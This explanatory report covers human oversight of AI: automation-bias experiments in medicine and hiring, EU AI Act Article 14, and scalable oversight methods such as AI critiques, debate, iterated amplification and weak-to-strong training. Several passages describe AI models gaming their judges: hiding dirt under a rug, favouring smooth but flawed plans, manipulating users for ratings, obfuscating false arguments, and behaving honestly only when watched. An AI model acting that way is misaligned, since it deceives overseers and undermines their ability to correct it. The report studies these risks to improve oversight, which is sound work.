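People who check an AI's outputs catch some of its errors, miss others, and sometimes overrule it when it is right. How often they do each depends heavily on the task and how the work is set up. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, where doctors already use AI tools and researchers can usually establish the correct diagnosis. Only a few experiments concern hiring.

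### Accepting wrong advice

In a crossover experiment, 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals each examined 200 MRI scans for a torn knee ligament twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI's diagnosis on the screen and once without. With the AI, they made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of those mistakes (45.5%), a clinician who had been right unaided gave a wrong diagnosis after seeing the AI's wrong one. The researchers counted these cases as automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026), a paper on liability by the founder of a compliance firm, cites the 45.5% figure as an example of a failure that Article 14(4)(b) anticipates but cannot prevent.

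But 45.5% is a share of the few mistakes that remained when clinicians used the AI. Their accuracy rose from 87.2% without the AI to 96.4% with it. The AI alone was right in about 91% of readings, so clinicians who used it also did better than the AI. When the AI was wrong, they still gave the right diagnosis about two-thirds of the time.

The experiment's results on awareness are more worrying. Beforehand, the researchers showed the clinicians examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely, particularly when the screen showed that its confidence was low. The AI still misled clinicians most often where its confidence was only 25%, and in interviews afterwards they all denied that it had misled them. Because every clinician received the warning, the experiment can't show how much it helped, but it did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians.

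A second experiment found much heavier reliance. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, inexperienced radiologists graded 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

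According to the review, these figures do not carry over directly to practice because the AI was simulated. A tool that is right ten times in a row and then wrong in 30% of cases is also a harsh test. Part of the gap between the two experiments might be because the knee clinicians had seen the AI fail and could see how confident it was, whereas the radiologists had seen it succeed ten times in a row.

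*Check the box!* (Kupfer et al., 2023) studied automation bias in software that preselects job applicants. It found that how thoroughly people checked the software's output affected the quality of their decisions. For the bank's recruiter, checking thoroughly would mean opening the CVs behind the ranking.

### Rejecting good advice

Recruiters and bankers in an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had the opposite problem. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), had 528 people add up numbers against the clock and play a game that measured whether they repaid a loan. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. The inputs to a "generic" version included gender and nationality, which a "fair" version left out.

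Next, 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose which one in each pair to hire or lend to. Their pay depended on how the chosen applicant had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told those with AI which version they had and warned that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

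The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one, and they followed neither very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

The advice still changed who was chosen. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. With the fair version this preference disappeared, and with the generic version they discriminated against women and Italians. Human judgement reduced the effect of the AI's bias but did not remove it. In interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness.

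The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It is weaker evidence about the overseers Article 14 describes, because participants were paid a few euros to pick profitable applicants, and nobody had trained or assigned them to look for discrimination.

### Are people and AI better together?

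The meta-analysis *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to outperform the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse when it was the AI.

More recent evidence mostly fits this pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it, so the physicians who had it gained little from a tool that was better at the task than they were. Other trials have had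 different results, and *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* calls the evidence limited and mixed.

Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, simulated a remedy in which predictions likely to be poor are withheld and those cases are left to the clinician. This helped when the clinician was more accurate than the AI, but showing every prediction worked better when the AI was more accurate.

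Article 14, however, aims to reduce risks rather than improve average accuracy. An overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy may still be worth having if they stop the few outputs that would do serious harm, but an average score will not show this benefit. As AI systems improve, the overseer's value will depend more and more on those few cases.

### Green's objection, and the reply

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents and argued that rules like Article 14 can do harm. Such rules let an organisation use a risky system on condition that a person oversees it. If people cannot reliably do this, the condition protects nobody, but it makes the system look acceptable and gives its makers someone else to blame. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) reports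 that Green called for evidence that people can oversee a system before a rule relies on them to do it. Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economics institute ZEW, similarly concluded that nobody should rely on oversight if tests find that it fails to prevent harm.

Australia's Robodebt scheme fits Green's description. Between 2016 and 2019 it matched tax and welfare records to find people who might owe money. Employees were formally responsible for reviewing the debt notices. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, says many processed the notices without proper review because management set targets for volume.

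Sterz and colleagues accept that the evidence is mixed, but reply that people have successfully caught errors in some settings, and that research keeps finding ways to help them. Whether oversight works then depends on how an organisation designs it. They propose that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if four conditions hold. In September 2025, in *TechDispatch #2/2025*, EDPS built on these conditions and criticised twelve common assumptions about oversight. Seven of the assumptions correspond fairly closely to one of the conditions:

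| Condition | What the overseer needs | Assumptions that EDPS criticises |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | An available action that would avert the harm | Operators have the authority to decide; they have working means to override the system |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to recognise the risk and choose the right action | The system will hand unusual cases to a person; explanations improve oversight; operators know what to do |
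| Self-control | The ability to decide on an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Operators are able to do the task |
| Fitting intentions | The wish to reduce the risk | Operators will have such intentions |

The other five assumptions concern how far to rely on oversight. They are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected, that automation does not influence human judgement, that a decision is not automated if a person supervises it, that people and machines work better together, and that oversight can make up for a system's defects.

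An overseer can lack causal power even when the system lets them override its output. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined how much help they received. Advisers could change the result, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene, and that some managers discouraged or forbade changes.

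Explanations are less certain to help than Article 14(4)(c), on interpreting outputs, might suggest. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* (2023) reports an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy by over 11 percentage points. When the AI also explained its predictions, accuracy still fell by about nine percentage points.

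Changing which outputs people see may work better. The researchers in the knee experiment used the existing readings to estimate what would have happened if they had hidden the AI's diagnosis for the 16 scans on which it was most likely to mislead. Cases of automation bias would have fallen by 42%, while the AI would have corrected only 3% fewer of the clinicians' own errors. Total mistakes would have fallen by 9%. Nobody repeated the experiment with those diagnoses hidden.

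Design clearly matters, which shows that oversight can work. This does not fully answer Green, who complains that organisations rely on oversight without checking whether it works. Article 14 partly meets this complaint by requiring oversight to be effective and by keeping the provider's other duties in place. It is harder to say how anyone would prove that oversight had failed.

### Awareness and its limits

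Article 14(4)(b) requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, not that they be free of it. The knee clinicians knew the AI could be wrong, but it still misled them. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording while overseers still accept bad outputs.

The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to display a notice. They reject that reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective. Providers therefore have to check whether their measures work, they argue, and the occurrence of automation bias could count as evidence that a provider has failed. Their reading makes better sense of the article as a whole, though a provider could answer that the legislator wrote "aware" rather than "avoid". No court can settle the point before Article 14 applies.

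Responsibility for automation bias is also divided awkwardly. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias also depends on tiredness, workload and training, which the deployer controls. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, but Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should still have to address it, because Article 26(2) requires them to give overseers the necessary training and support.

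It is also hard to prove that an overseer was biased. If the bank's recruiter accepts one bad ranking, they may have read every CV and happened to agree with it. Showing bias usually takes many decisions, and often an experiment. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might look at the time stamps on decisions. A log showing that a recruiter approved each list of 200 applicants within five seconds would be fairly strong evidence.

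Sometimes people will disagree about whether the output was wrong. Suppose a tool selects four of ten men and three of ten women for interview. Some providers might adopt a test that requires the lower selection rate to be at least 80% of the higher. The tool would fail that test, because the women's rate is 75% of the men's. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law depends more on context than on a fixed ratio. Without a correct answer to compare with, nobody can say whether the recruiter relied on the tool too much.

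A provider that urges overseers to distrust the tool might lead them to reject more good advice. The Joint Research Centre's professionals already ignored much of the good advice they received, and automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that needless corrections would harm deployers and the people whose applications they decide.

### Checklists or experiments?

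Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, compare two ways to find out whether an organisation complies. With a checklist, an auditor confirms, for example, that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that a stop button exists. This is cheap, but the bank could tick every box without learning whether its recruiters would notice a bad ranking.

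In an empirical test, overseers monitor the system for a set period while testers record which errors the overseers catch and whether they override the right outputs. This measures whether oversight is effective, which is the purpose of Article 14. But the test requires people who can design it and interpret the results, and those results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Someone also has to decide whether to repeat the test after each update. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with the checklist and running a test when it leaves doubt.

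Medical researchers have already built roughly the right kind of test. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, with and without a commercial AI product, at least four weeks apart. The AI produced at least one false alarm on half of the scans. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used simulated patients to measure both the benefit of a voice-based assistant and doctors' overreliance on it before any clinic adopted it.

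The maker of a CV tool could do something similar on a smaller scale. A dozen recruiters could assess the same applications with and without the tool, some weeks apart. The tester would first plant a few faults in the tool's rankings, using the "forced error" mode that AESIA recommends, and should then count both the bad rankings recruiters catch and the good ones they make worse. The draft European standard's clause on testing for automation bias may eventually make such tests more common.

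Planted errors matter because ordinary records can be ambiguous. EDPS cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may approve everything, but a perfect overseer would also agree in 95% of cases with a system that was right 95% of the time. Airports avoid this problem by inserting fake images of weapons into real X-ray screening at unpredictable moments, so they know how many each screener should have found. A false alarm there takes only a minute or two to resolve. The stakes in hiring are higher, so the bank should plant errors only in AESIA's test environments.

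### An illustrative example: 1,000 outputs a day

This invented example shows how much depends on which outputs a person checks. A system produces 1,000 outputs a day, and 50 are wrong. An overseer re-examines a random tenth of the outputs and catches 60% of the errors among them. That 60% rate is slightly below what the knee clinicians managed when their AI was wrong, and well above the radiologists' rate.

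The 100 re-examined outputs contain five errors on average. The overseer catches three, so 47 of the 50 errors remain. In general, the number of errors left is *N* × *e* × (1 − *s* × *c*), where *N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share that are wrong, *s* is the share of the wrong outputs that the overseer sees, and *c* is the share of those that the overseer catches. Here that is 1,000 × 0.05 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) = 47. If the overseer caught every error they saw (*c* = 1), 45 would still remain.

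Alerts can raise *s* without adding work. Suppose the system flags 100 outputs as doubtful and the overseer examines those instead of a random tenth:

| What the overseer examines | Errors seen | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 5 | 3 | 47 |
| 100 flagged by weak alerts, which find 20% of errors | 10 | 6 | 44 |
| 100 flagged by good alerts, which find 70% of errors | 35 | 21 | 29 |
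| The same good alerts, but false alarms wear the overseer down to a 40% catch rate | 35 | 14 | 36 |
| All 1,000, still at a 60% catch rate | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The last row is probably too optimistic, since it involves ten times the work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave experts 20 minutes to oversee an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

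Even with good alerts, nobody sees the 15 errors a day that go unflagged. These may be the worst ones, because a system is unlikely to flag errors it makes with high confidence. A sensible overseer would therefore reserve some time for random checks.

The table also assumes that the overseer never changes a correct output to a wrong one. The random sample contains 95 correct outputs, and if the overseer wrongly changes four of them, the day ends with 51 errors, one more than with no overseer. Good alerts reduce this danger because they direct the overseer to fewer correct outputs and many more wrong ones.

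Random checks can also reveal patterns of error. Three caught errors a day add up to 60 in a month of 20 working days. If 40 of these concern applicants with career gaps, the bank can report the pattern and the provider can correct the tool, which might remove far more errors than the overseer could by hand. But the overseer should not treat the share of errors found as the tool's error rate. Three errors found in 100 outputs suggest a rate of 3%, when the true rate is 5%. The EDPS adds that random checks often happen after decisions have taken effect, so an applicant outside the sample may never learn of the mistake.

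### Outputs that a person can judge

In the knee experiment, the researchers knew from surgery or from a panel of senior doctors which diagnoses were correct, and the clinicians were right 87% of the time without help. The illustrative overseer likewise catches 60% of the errors because a second look at an output is usually informative. *Beyond Automation*, a paper on medical responsibility, says a clinician needs knowledge, authority, time, information and independence to challenge a system. A hospital or a bank can provide most of these.

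All of this assumes that a competent person with enough time and information could usually tell a good output from a bad one. That is reasonable for a CV, which a recruiter can read. The assumption weakens as outputs become harder to check, and the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more when they find its output difficult to verify. It does not hold for the graders in the honesty experiment, because a whole week, a clear screen and full authority to reject the plan would not have helped them.

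## What is scalable oversight, and how do its methods work?

More time would not help the graders in the honesty experiment, so researchers in scalable oversight try to give graders an easier question. A grader might settle one dispute about a long plan, or combine the answers to several smaller questions, instead of deciding whether the whole plan would work.

### From expensive feedback to feedback that people cannot give

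Amodei and colleagues described the problem in 2016, assuming that people could judge an AI system's work but did not have time to do so often. In their example, a robot that cleans an office should ideally aim for the result its user would be happiest with after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend hours on each of thousands of training attempts, so the developer relies on signs that are quicker to check, such as whether any dirt is visible. A robot trained only to leave no visible dirt may learn to hide it under the rug.

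The main proposal was to inspect thoroughly only a small share of the robot's attempts, perhaps one in ten. The robot would see its true score on those attempts and learn which easily observed signs predict it. Since a thorough inspection includes the floor under the rug, the robot would have a reason not to hide dirt there.

This works only if the inspection gives the right answer. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described tasks for which it would not. They called these tasks "beyond human scale" and gave the examples of making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. No one person can take in enough information to judge how well an AI system is doing these things. People could perhaps judge an economic policy by watching growth for several years, but that is very slow feedback for training.

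*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) centers its definition on supervision, in the form of labels, rewards or critiques, that stays reliable after models reach roughly human-level performance, including when a model knows things its supervisors don't or is trying to mislead them. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) describes the problem as how to provide "accurate training supervision" when tasks are too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

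Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call scalable oversight "amplified oversight" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Their standard is that the feedback on an answer should be as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind the answer and had unlimited time to reflect. Cost still matters under the newer definitions, because human judges remain slow and expensive, but a bigger budget would not solve this problem as it would have solved the 2016 one.

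### What happens when the judge is wrong

Suppose the graders approve 80% of sound plans, and 90% of plans that have a hidden flaw but read more smoothly. A model then earns an average score of 0.8 for writing only sound plans and 0.9 for writing only smooth, flawed ones. Training therefore pushes the model towards the flawed plans, even if the model has no intention to deceive.

Random mistakes do less harm, because they favour no particular kind of answer and partly cancel out over many examples. But human mistakes often follow a pattern. Shah and colleagues report that models trained to predict human ratings tend to favour long answers and answers that flatter the rater's views. Tired raters may make this worse by relying on length as a sign of quality. Christiano and colleagues warn that a system trained to maximise user satisfaction may keep up false appearances or manipulate users into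 giving high ratings.

Even experts with a definite answer to check against can mark good work wrong. In *TheoPhysEval* (2026), Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues gave AI agents 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists had supplied the problems and their solutions, and a world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, gave the right final answer to 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of these 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, subtle errors turned up in the original solutions. Once the specialists corrected the errors, all of the disputed answers proved right.

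Using the wrong marks in training would have taught the model to reproduce the specialists' mistakes, but this was only a test. The physicists could correct the errors because they could rework each problem, and because the disagreement showed them which answers to check. If Astra had made the same mistake as a specialist, they might never have noticed. The graders in the honesty experiment have a harder task because they have no answer to recalculate and no reason to recheck a flawed plan that they like.

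### Reward models and the five methods

Most scalable oversight methods build on reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) set out as a research direction. People rate or compare some of a model's outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The developer then trains the first model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so people do not have to rate every output.

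Reward modelling can train a system to do things that its users cannot do themselves, if they can recognise success. Someone who cannot program a robot to do a backflip can still see whether it has done one. Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. They acknowledge exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where checking an answer given without explanation can be as hard as working it out. Asking for an explanation usually helps, because it is easier to check than to produce.

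The methods below are for tasks where judging the result is itself too hard.

| Method | Who judges | What they judge | How the verdict trains the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written critiques | A person who has read a model's criticisms | The answer | The ratings train a reward model, which scores further answers |
| Debate | A person, or a model that predicts the person's verdicts | Which of two AI debaters won | The winner gains a reward and the loser an equal penalty |
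| Iterated amplification | A person working with copies of the model | The answers to smaller questions | The model learns to give the combined answer by itself |
| Recursive reward modelling | A person helped by models trained earlier | The new model's work | The ratings train a reward model, which scores further work |
| Weak-to-strong training | A less capable model, standing in for a person | The training questions | The stronger model learns from the weaker one's labels |

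### AI-written critiques

The simplest way to help a judge is to point out possible mistakes. A model writes an answer, a critic model lists what might be wrong with it, and a person reads both before rating the answer. In the honesty experiment, the critic might note that the plan involves telling the model under test that researchers are watching, so the model could behave honestly only during the test. A grader who had missed this could probably see immediately that it matters.

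Developers can train the critic in several ways. According to Shah and colleagues, Saunders and colleagues trained a critic on criticisms written by people, and McAleese and colleagues used human feedback to train one that finds bugs in code. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model takes over much of the judging. It criticises and revises answers according to a written list of principles, and the developer uses the results in further training.

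A critique can be wrong, and a person who cannot judge the answer may not be able to judge the critique either. A critic trained on human ratings might also become persuasive instead of accurate. Shah and colleagues warn that raters who receive a convincing explanation may start deferring to the AI every time. This is the automation bias that Article 14 is meant to keep recruiters aware of, but here it would affect what the model learns.

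### Debate

If a person cannot tell whether a critique is right, another model can criticise the critique. Debate continues this exchange until it reaches a point that the person can settle. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the basic game:

1. Two AI debaters receive a question.
2. Each of them states an answer, and they may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
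4. A person reads the debate and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. The winner's reward equals the loser's penalty, and training makes both debaters more likely to argue in ways that win.

A model can learn the game by playing against copies of itself, as chess and Go programs do. A reward model can save human time by learning to predict the person's verdicts and then judging most of the debates. After training, the model can answer a question without holding a debate.

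This could save the judge work on a long code change. Suppose a developer is training a model to write software, and the model produces a 6,000-line change to a company's invoicing program. An engineer might need days to check it all. In a debate based on an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, one debater defends the code and the other reviews it.

The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong total for a particular invoice. The coder traces the calculation step by step and argues that the total is right. The reviewer then disputes a single step, which uses a library (a package of ready-made code), and claims that the library rounds amounts differently. The coder cites the library's documentation, but the reviewer answers that it describes version 5, while the company still runs version 4.

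The judge reads one line of the file that lists the company's software versions. If the line lists version 4, the reviewer wins, and training makes the coder less likely to write code with this kind of fault. If it lists version 5, the coder wins, and training makes the reviewer less likely to raise false alarms. The judge does not need to read the 6,000-line change or even understand the function.

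The judge can learn about the whole change from one line only because the reviewer could have attacked any part of it. If a strong reviewer's best objection fails, the change probably has no worse fault. A weak reviewer might miss the real fault, and the coder would then earn a reward for bad code.

Debate therefore depends on the claim, which Irving and colleagues call central, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as a question for experiments and give several reasons to doubt it. People tend to accept arguments for things they already believe, so an honest debater might fail to change a judge's mind. A dispute may also depend on concepts the judge doesn't know, as in a proof thousands of pages long. The debaters would then have to continue until they reached a step simple enough for the judge to check without understanding the rest.

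### What the complexity result promises

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how hard a question debate can settle in principle. They replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. How much such a program can do depends on the help it gets:

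- By itself, it can answer the questions in a class called P.
- If someone supplies a solution for it to check, it can deal with the class NP. A person can similarly check a completed sudoku that they could not have solved.
- If it judges a debate between perfect players, it can settle any question in PSPACE. This class contains everything that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if the calculation takes exponentially many steps.

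Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE is far larger than NP, though nobody has proved it. The theorem works because a debate has the same structure as a PSPACE question. If Alice makes the statements *x* and Bob the replies *y*, then Alice can win on question *q* exactly when

∃*x*₁ ∀*y*₁ ∃*x*₂ ∀*y*₂ … *H*(*q*, *x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂, …) = 1.

This means that Alice can choose an opening statement, and then a response to each of Bob's replies, so that the judge *H* decides for her whatever Bob says.

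An example with prime numbers shows how a weak judge can catch a more powerful debater's false claim. There are 78,498 primes below one million, but Alice claims there are 78,499. Bob asks her how many are in each half of the range. She says 41,538 and 36,961, and the judge confirms that these add up to her total. The first figure is correct, so Bob challenges the second. Alice then has to split that half in two and give a count for each part. They repeat this until only one number is left, after about 20 rounds, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge can therefore catch the error with some addition and one simple test, without counting the primes.

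In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues calculated how much of a debate the judge has to read. Alice writes down every step of a calculation, and Bob either accepts it or points to one faulty step. For a calculation of *s* elementary logical operations, the judge needs to read at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (each a single 0 or 1). For about a million operations (2²⁰), that is 23 bits. Twenty of them identify the disputed step, and the other three give its two inputs and its output.

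The theorem implies that, in principle, the judge's limited ability need not limit what debate can teach a model. But the proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, with unlimited computing power, and that the judge never makes a mistake. It therefore doesn't show that debate will work with real models and people, and Irving and colleagues describe their complexity arguments as "analogies only".

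Later work has relaxed the assumption about computing power. In the original framework, an honest debater might have to simulate an exponential number of steps, which no real model could do. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed versions in which the honest debater needs only polynomially many steps, even against a dishonest opponent that uses exponentially many. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. In the invoicing example, the coder would have to document in advance how and why every part of the change works.

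The theorem shows that an honest winning strategy exists, but it also leaves open whether a model will find that strategy during training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who do not know the judge's standard and have to infer it from the verdicts. It constructs cases in which opposing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes.

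They also found that an occasional wrong verdict can greatly increase the learner's mistakes. In some of their cases, the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but if the judge errs in *k* rounds, every learner makes a number of mistakes at least proportional to *d* × *k*. In ordinary online learning, by contrast, the learner's error rate eventually falls to about the rate of wrong feedback. These are worst cases, and human judges may do better, but the results give reason not to treat judging errors as mere noise.

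Lechner and colleagues also question whether PSPACE is the right comparison. They argue that an AI system will probably surpass people by having learned more about the world, not by solving the hardest problems in a class like PSPACE. If so, how models learn from debates matters more than how much computation the debaters could do in theory.

### Prover-estimator debate

Some arguments are wrong even though nobody can find the mistake. Suppose a number is the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice, a dishonest debater, claims that it is prime. She divides the possible values of the smaller factor into four ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor. One of the four claims must be false, but Bob, who is honest, cannot tell which. If he has to pick one to attack, he will probably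 pick a true one and lose.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A coder could use the same trick by splitting the claim "this change works" into parts so convoluted that the reviewer knows there is a bug but cannot find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* reports that the problem also arose without prompting in earlier experiments.

The paper's remedy is to let Bob express doubt without locating the mistake. Alice becomes the prover and Bob the estimator:

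1. Alice answers the question, and Bob estimates how likely it is that the claim in question is true.
2. Alice divides her argument into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. Alice chooses one subclaim to examine further and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

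Alice's initial reward is higher on average the more Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer. In later rounds, she gains if she correctly identifies the direction of an error in his probabilities and loses if she gets the direction wrong. The bigger the error, the more she can gain. Bob's rewards in these rounds are the opposite of hers.

With the large number, Bob can say that it is almost certainly not prime, that exactly one of the four subclaims is false, and that each is therefore 75% likely to be true. Suppose, to simplify, that Alice picks a subclaim and a person can check it directly. If she says that 75% is too low, she will gain 0.25 three times in four and lose 0.75 the fourth time, for an average gain of zero. She also gets almost no initial reward, because Bob disagreed with her answer from the start, so dividing the argument into obscure parts no longer helps her.

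The paper proves two guarantees. An honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her subclaims correctly and her argument is stable, meaning small changes in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion only slightly. An honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice, whether or not her argument is stable, with computing effort not much greater than hers. Bob's effort grows very quickly with the number of subclaims in each round, so Alice has to divide her argument into only a few subclaims at a time.

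The paper measures stability with a number, ρ. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρ × ε. Suppose two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works. The majority holds even if one-sixth of all the studies are flawed, and the paper calculates that ρ is 4 for this argument. An argument in which ten steps must all be correct has a ρ of 10, so a 1% chance of error in each step could mean a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

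The protocol can therefore reject a correct argument that is too delicate, because it cannot distinguish such arguments from obfuscated false ones. For the invoicing program, the coder would need to supply enough tests that the case for the code did not depend on any single one. The theory is also still changing. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in its definition of stability, which three of the paper's authors found and corrected.

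### Building on smaller tasks

Iterated amplification splits the whole question into smaller ones, whereas debate follows one line of argument at a time. Suppose a person has to identify the biggest risks in a hundred-page design. They might ask what happens if the power fails, which parts have no backup, and so on. Separate copies of the model answer these questions, each from the relevant pages, and the person combines the answers. The model then trains on the combined answer until it can give a similar one by itself.

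The model learns to reproduce the combined answer, without anyone scoring the model's own answer. Christiano and colleagues expect that in many applications developers would instead use the person and the copies to produce a reward. Another model learns to imitate how the person divides questions and combines answers, so the person does not have to do this for every example.

At first the copies' answers are useless, and the model learns only from the easy questions that the person can answer alone. This makes it a slightly better assistant, which lets the person answer slightly harder questions, and the process repeats. Suppose the person always uses five copies and training works perfectly. After the first round, the model can do the work of one person. In the next round it learns from a person with five such assistants, a team of six. The equivalent team grows to 31 members in the round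 after that, and then to 156.

This growth depends on whether people can divide hard problems into useful parts. Christiano and colleagues used a computer program in place of the person in their experiments, so they could not test this. An overall judgement, such as whether an experiment would reveal dishonesty, may be more than the sum of smaller judgements.

Recursive reward modelling uses a similar idea to rate a model's work. For the honesty experiment, a developer might first train one helper to find flaws in similar past experiments and another to check statistics. People can judge these narrower tasks, so ordinary reward modelling can train the helpers. The graders read the helpers' reports before rating a plan, and a reward model learns from those ratings. Once the planning model is good enough, it can help people evaluate the next, more capable model.

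*AI Alignment* explains that only the first model in this chain learns from human feedback alone, and each later model relies on feedback from the one before it. A helper that consistently misses one kind of flaw could therefore mislead the judges of every later model. Shah and colleagues think the main difficulty is deciding which simpler tasks the helpers should learn.

### Weak-to-strong training

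All of these methods try to improve the verdict. Weak-to-strong training instead tries to get the model to learn the intended behavior from flawed verdicts. Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of human judges and a large model in place of a system more capable than people.

As *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes it, the procedure has three steps:

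1. Researchers train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. The supervisor labels a set of questions, with some mistakes, and a large model, the student, trains on those labels.
3. Researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Its score is the strong ceiling.

The student may do better than its supervisor because it has already learned much of what it needs in pretraining. Even imperfect labels can be enough to show it what the task is. But it may also learn to imitate the supervisor's mistakes. To measure how far it gets, Burns and colleagues calculate the performance gap recovered:

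performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5, or half of the gap. A result of 0 means that the student did no better than its supervisor, and 1 means that it matched the ceiling model despite training on flawed labels. Scores of 60%, 61% and 62% would also give 0.5, so the result is hard to interpret without the three scores.

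Burns and colleagues improved the student's performance by adding a training term that strengthens its confidence in its own predictions. The term discourages the student from copying labels it has good reason to doubt, but it could also entrench the student's own errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes that the supervisor still has to be fairly good, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes. Shah and colleagues prefer to focus on debate, partly because no theory yet guarantees what a student will learn from flawed labels.

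Researchers need correct labels to calculate the performance gap recovered, both to train the ceiling model and to mark all three models' answers. Nobody has such labels for the tasks that weak-to-strong training is ultimately meant for, so researchers must test it on questions whose answers they know and then judge whether the results would carry over to those tasks.

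## How well does scalable oversight work, and do developers use it?

Debate and AI-written critiques often help a weak judge reach more accurate verdicts, but some experiments have found no benefit. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind showed that training with debate can keep a model from learning to fool its judge. Most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. There is little public evidence that developers use these methods on the models they release.

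### Early experiments

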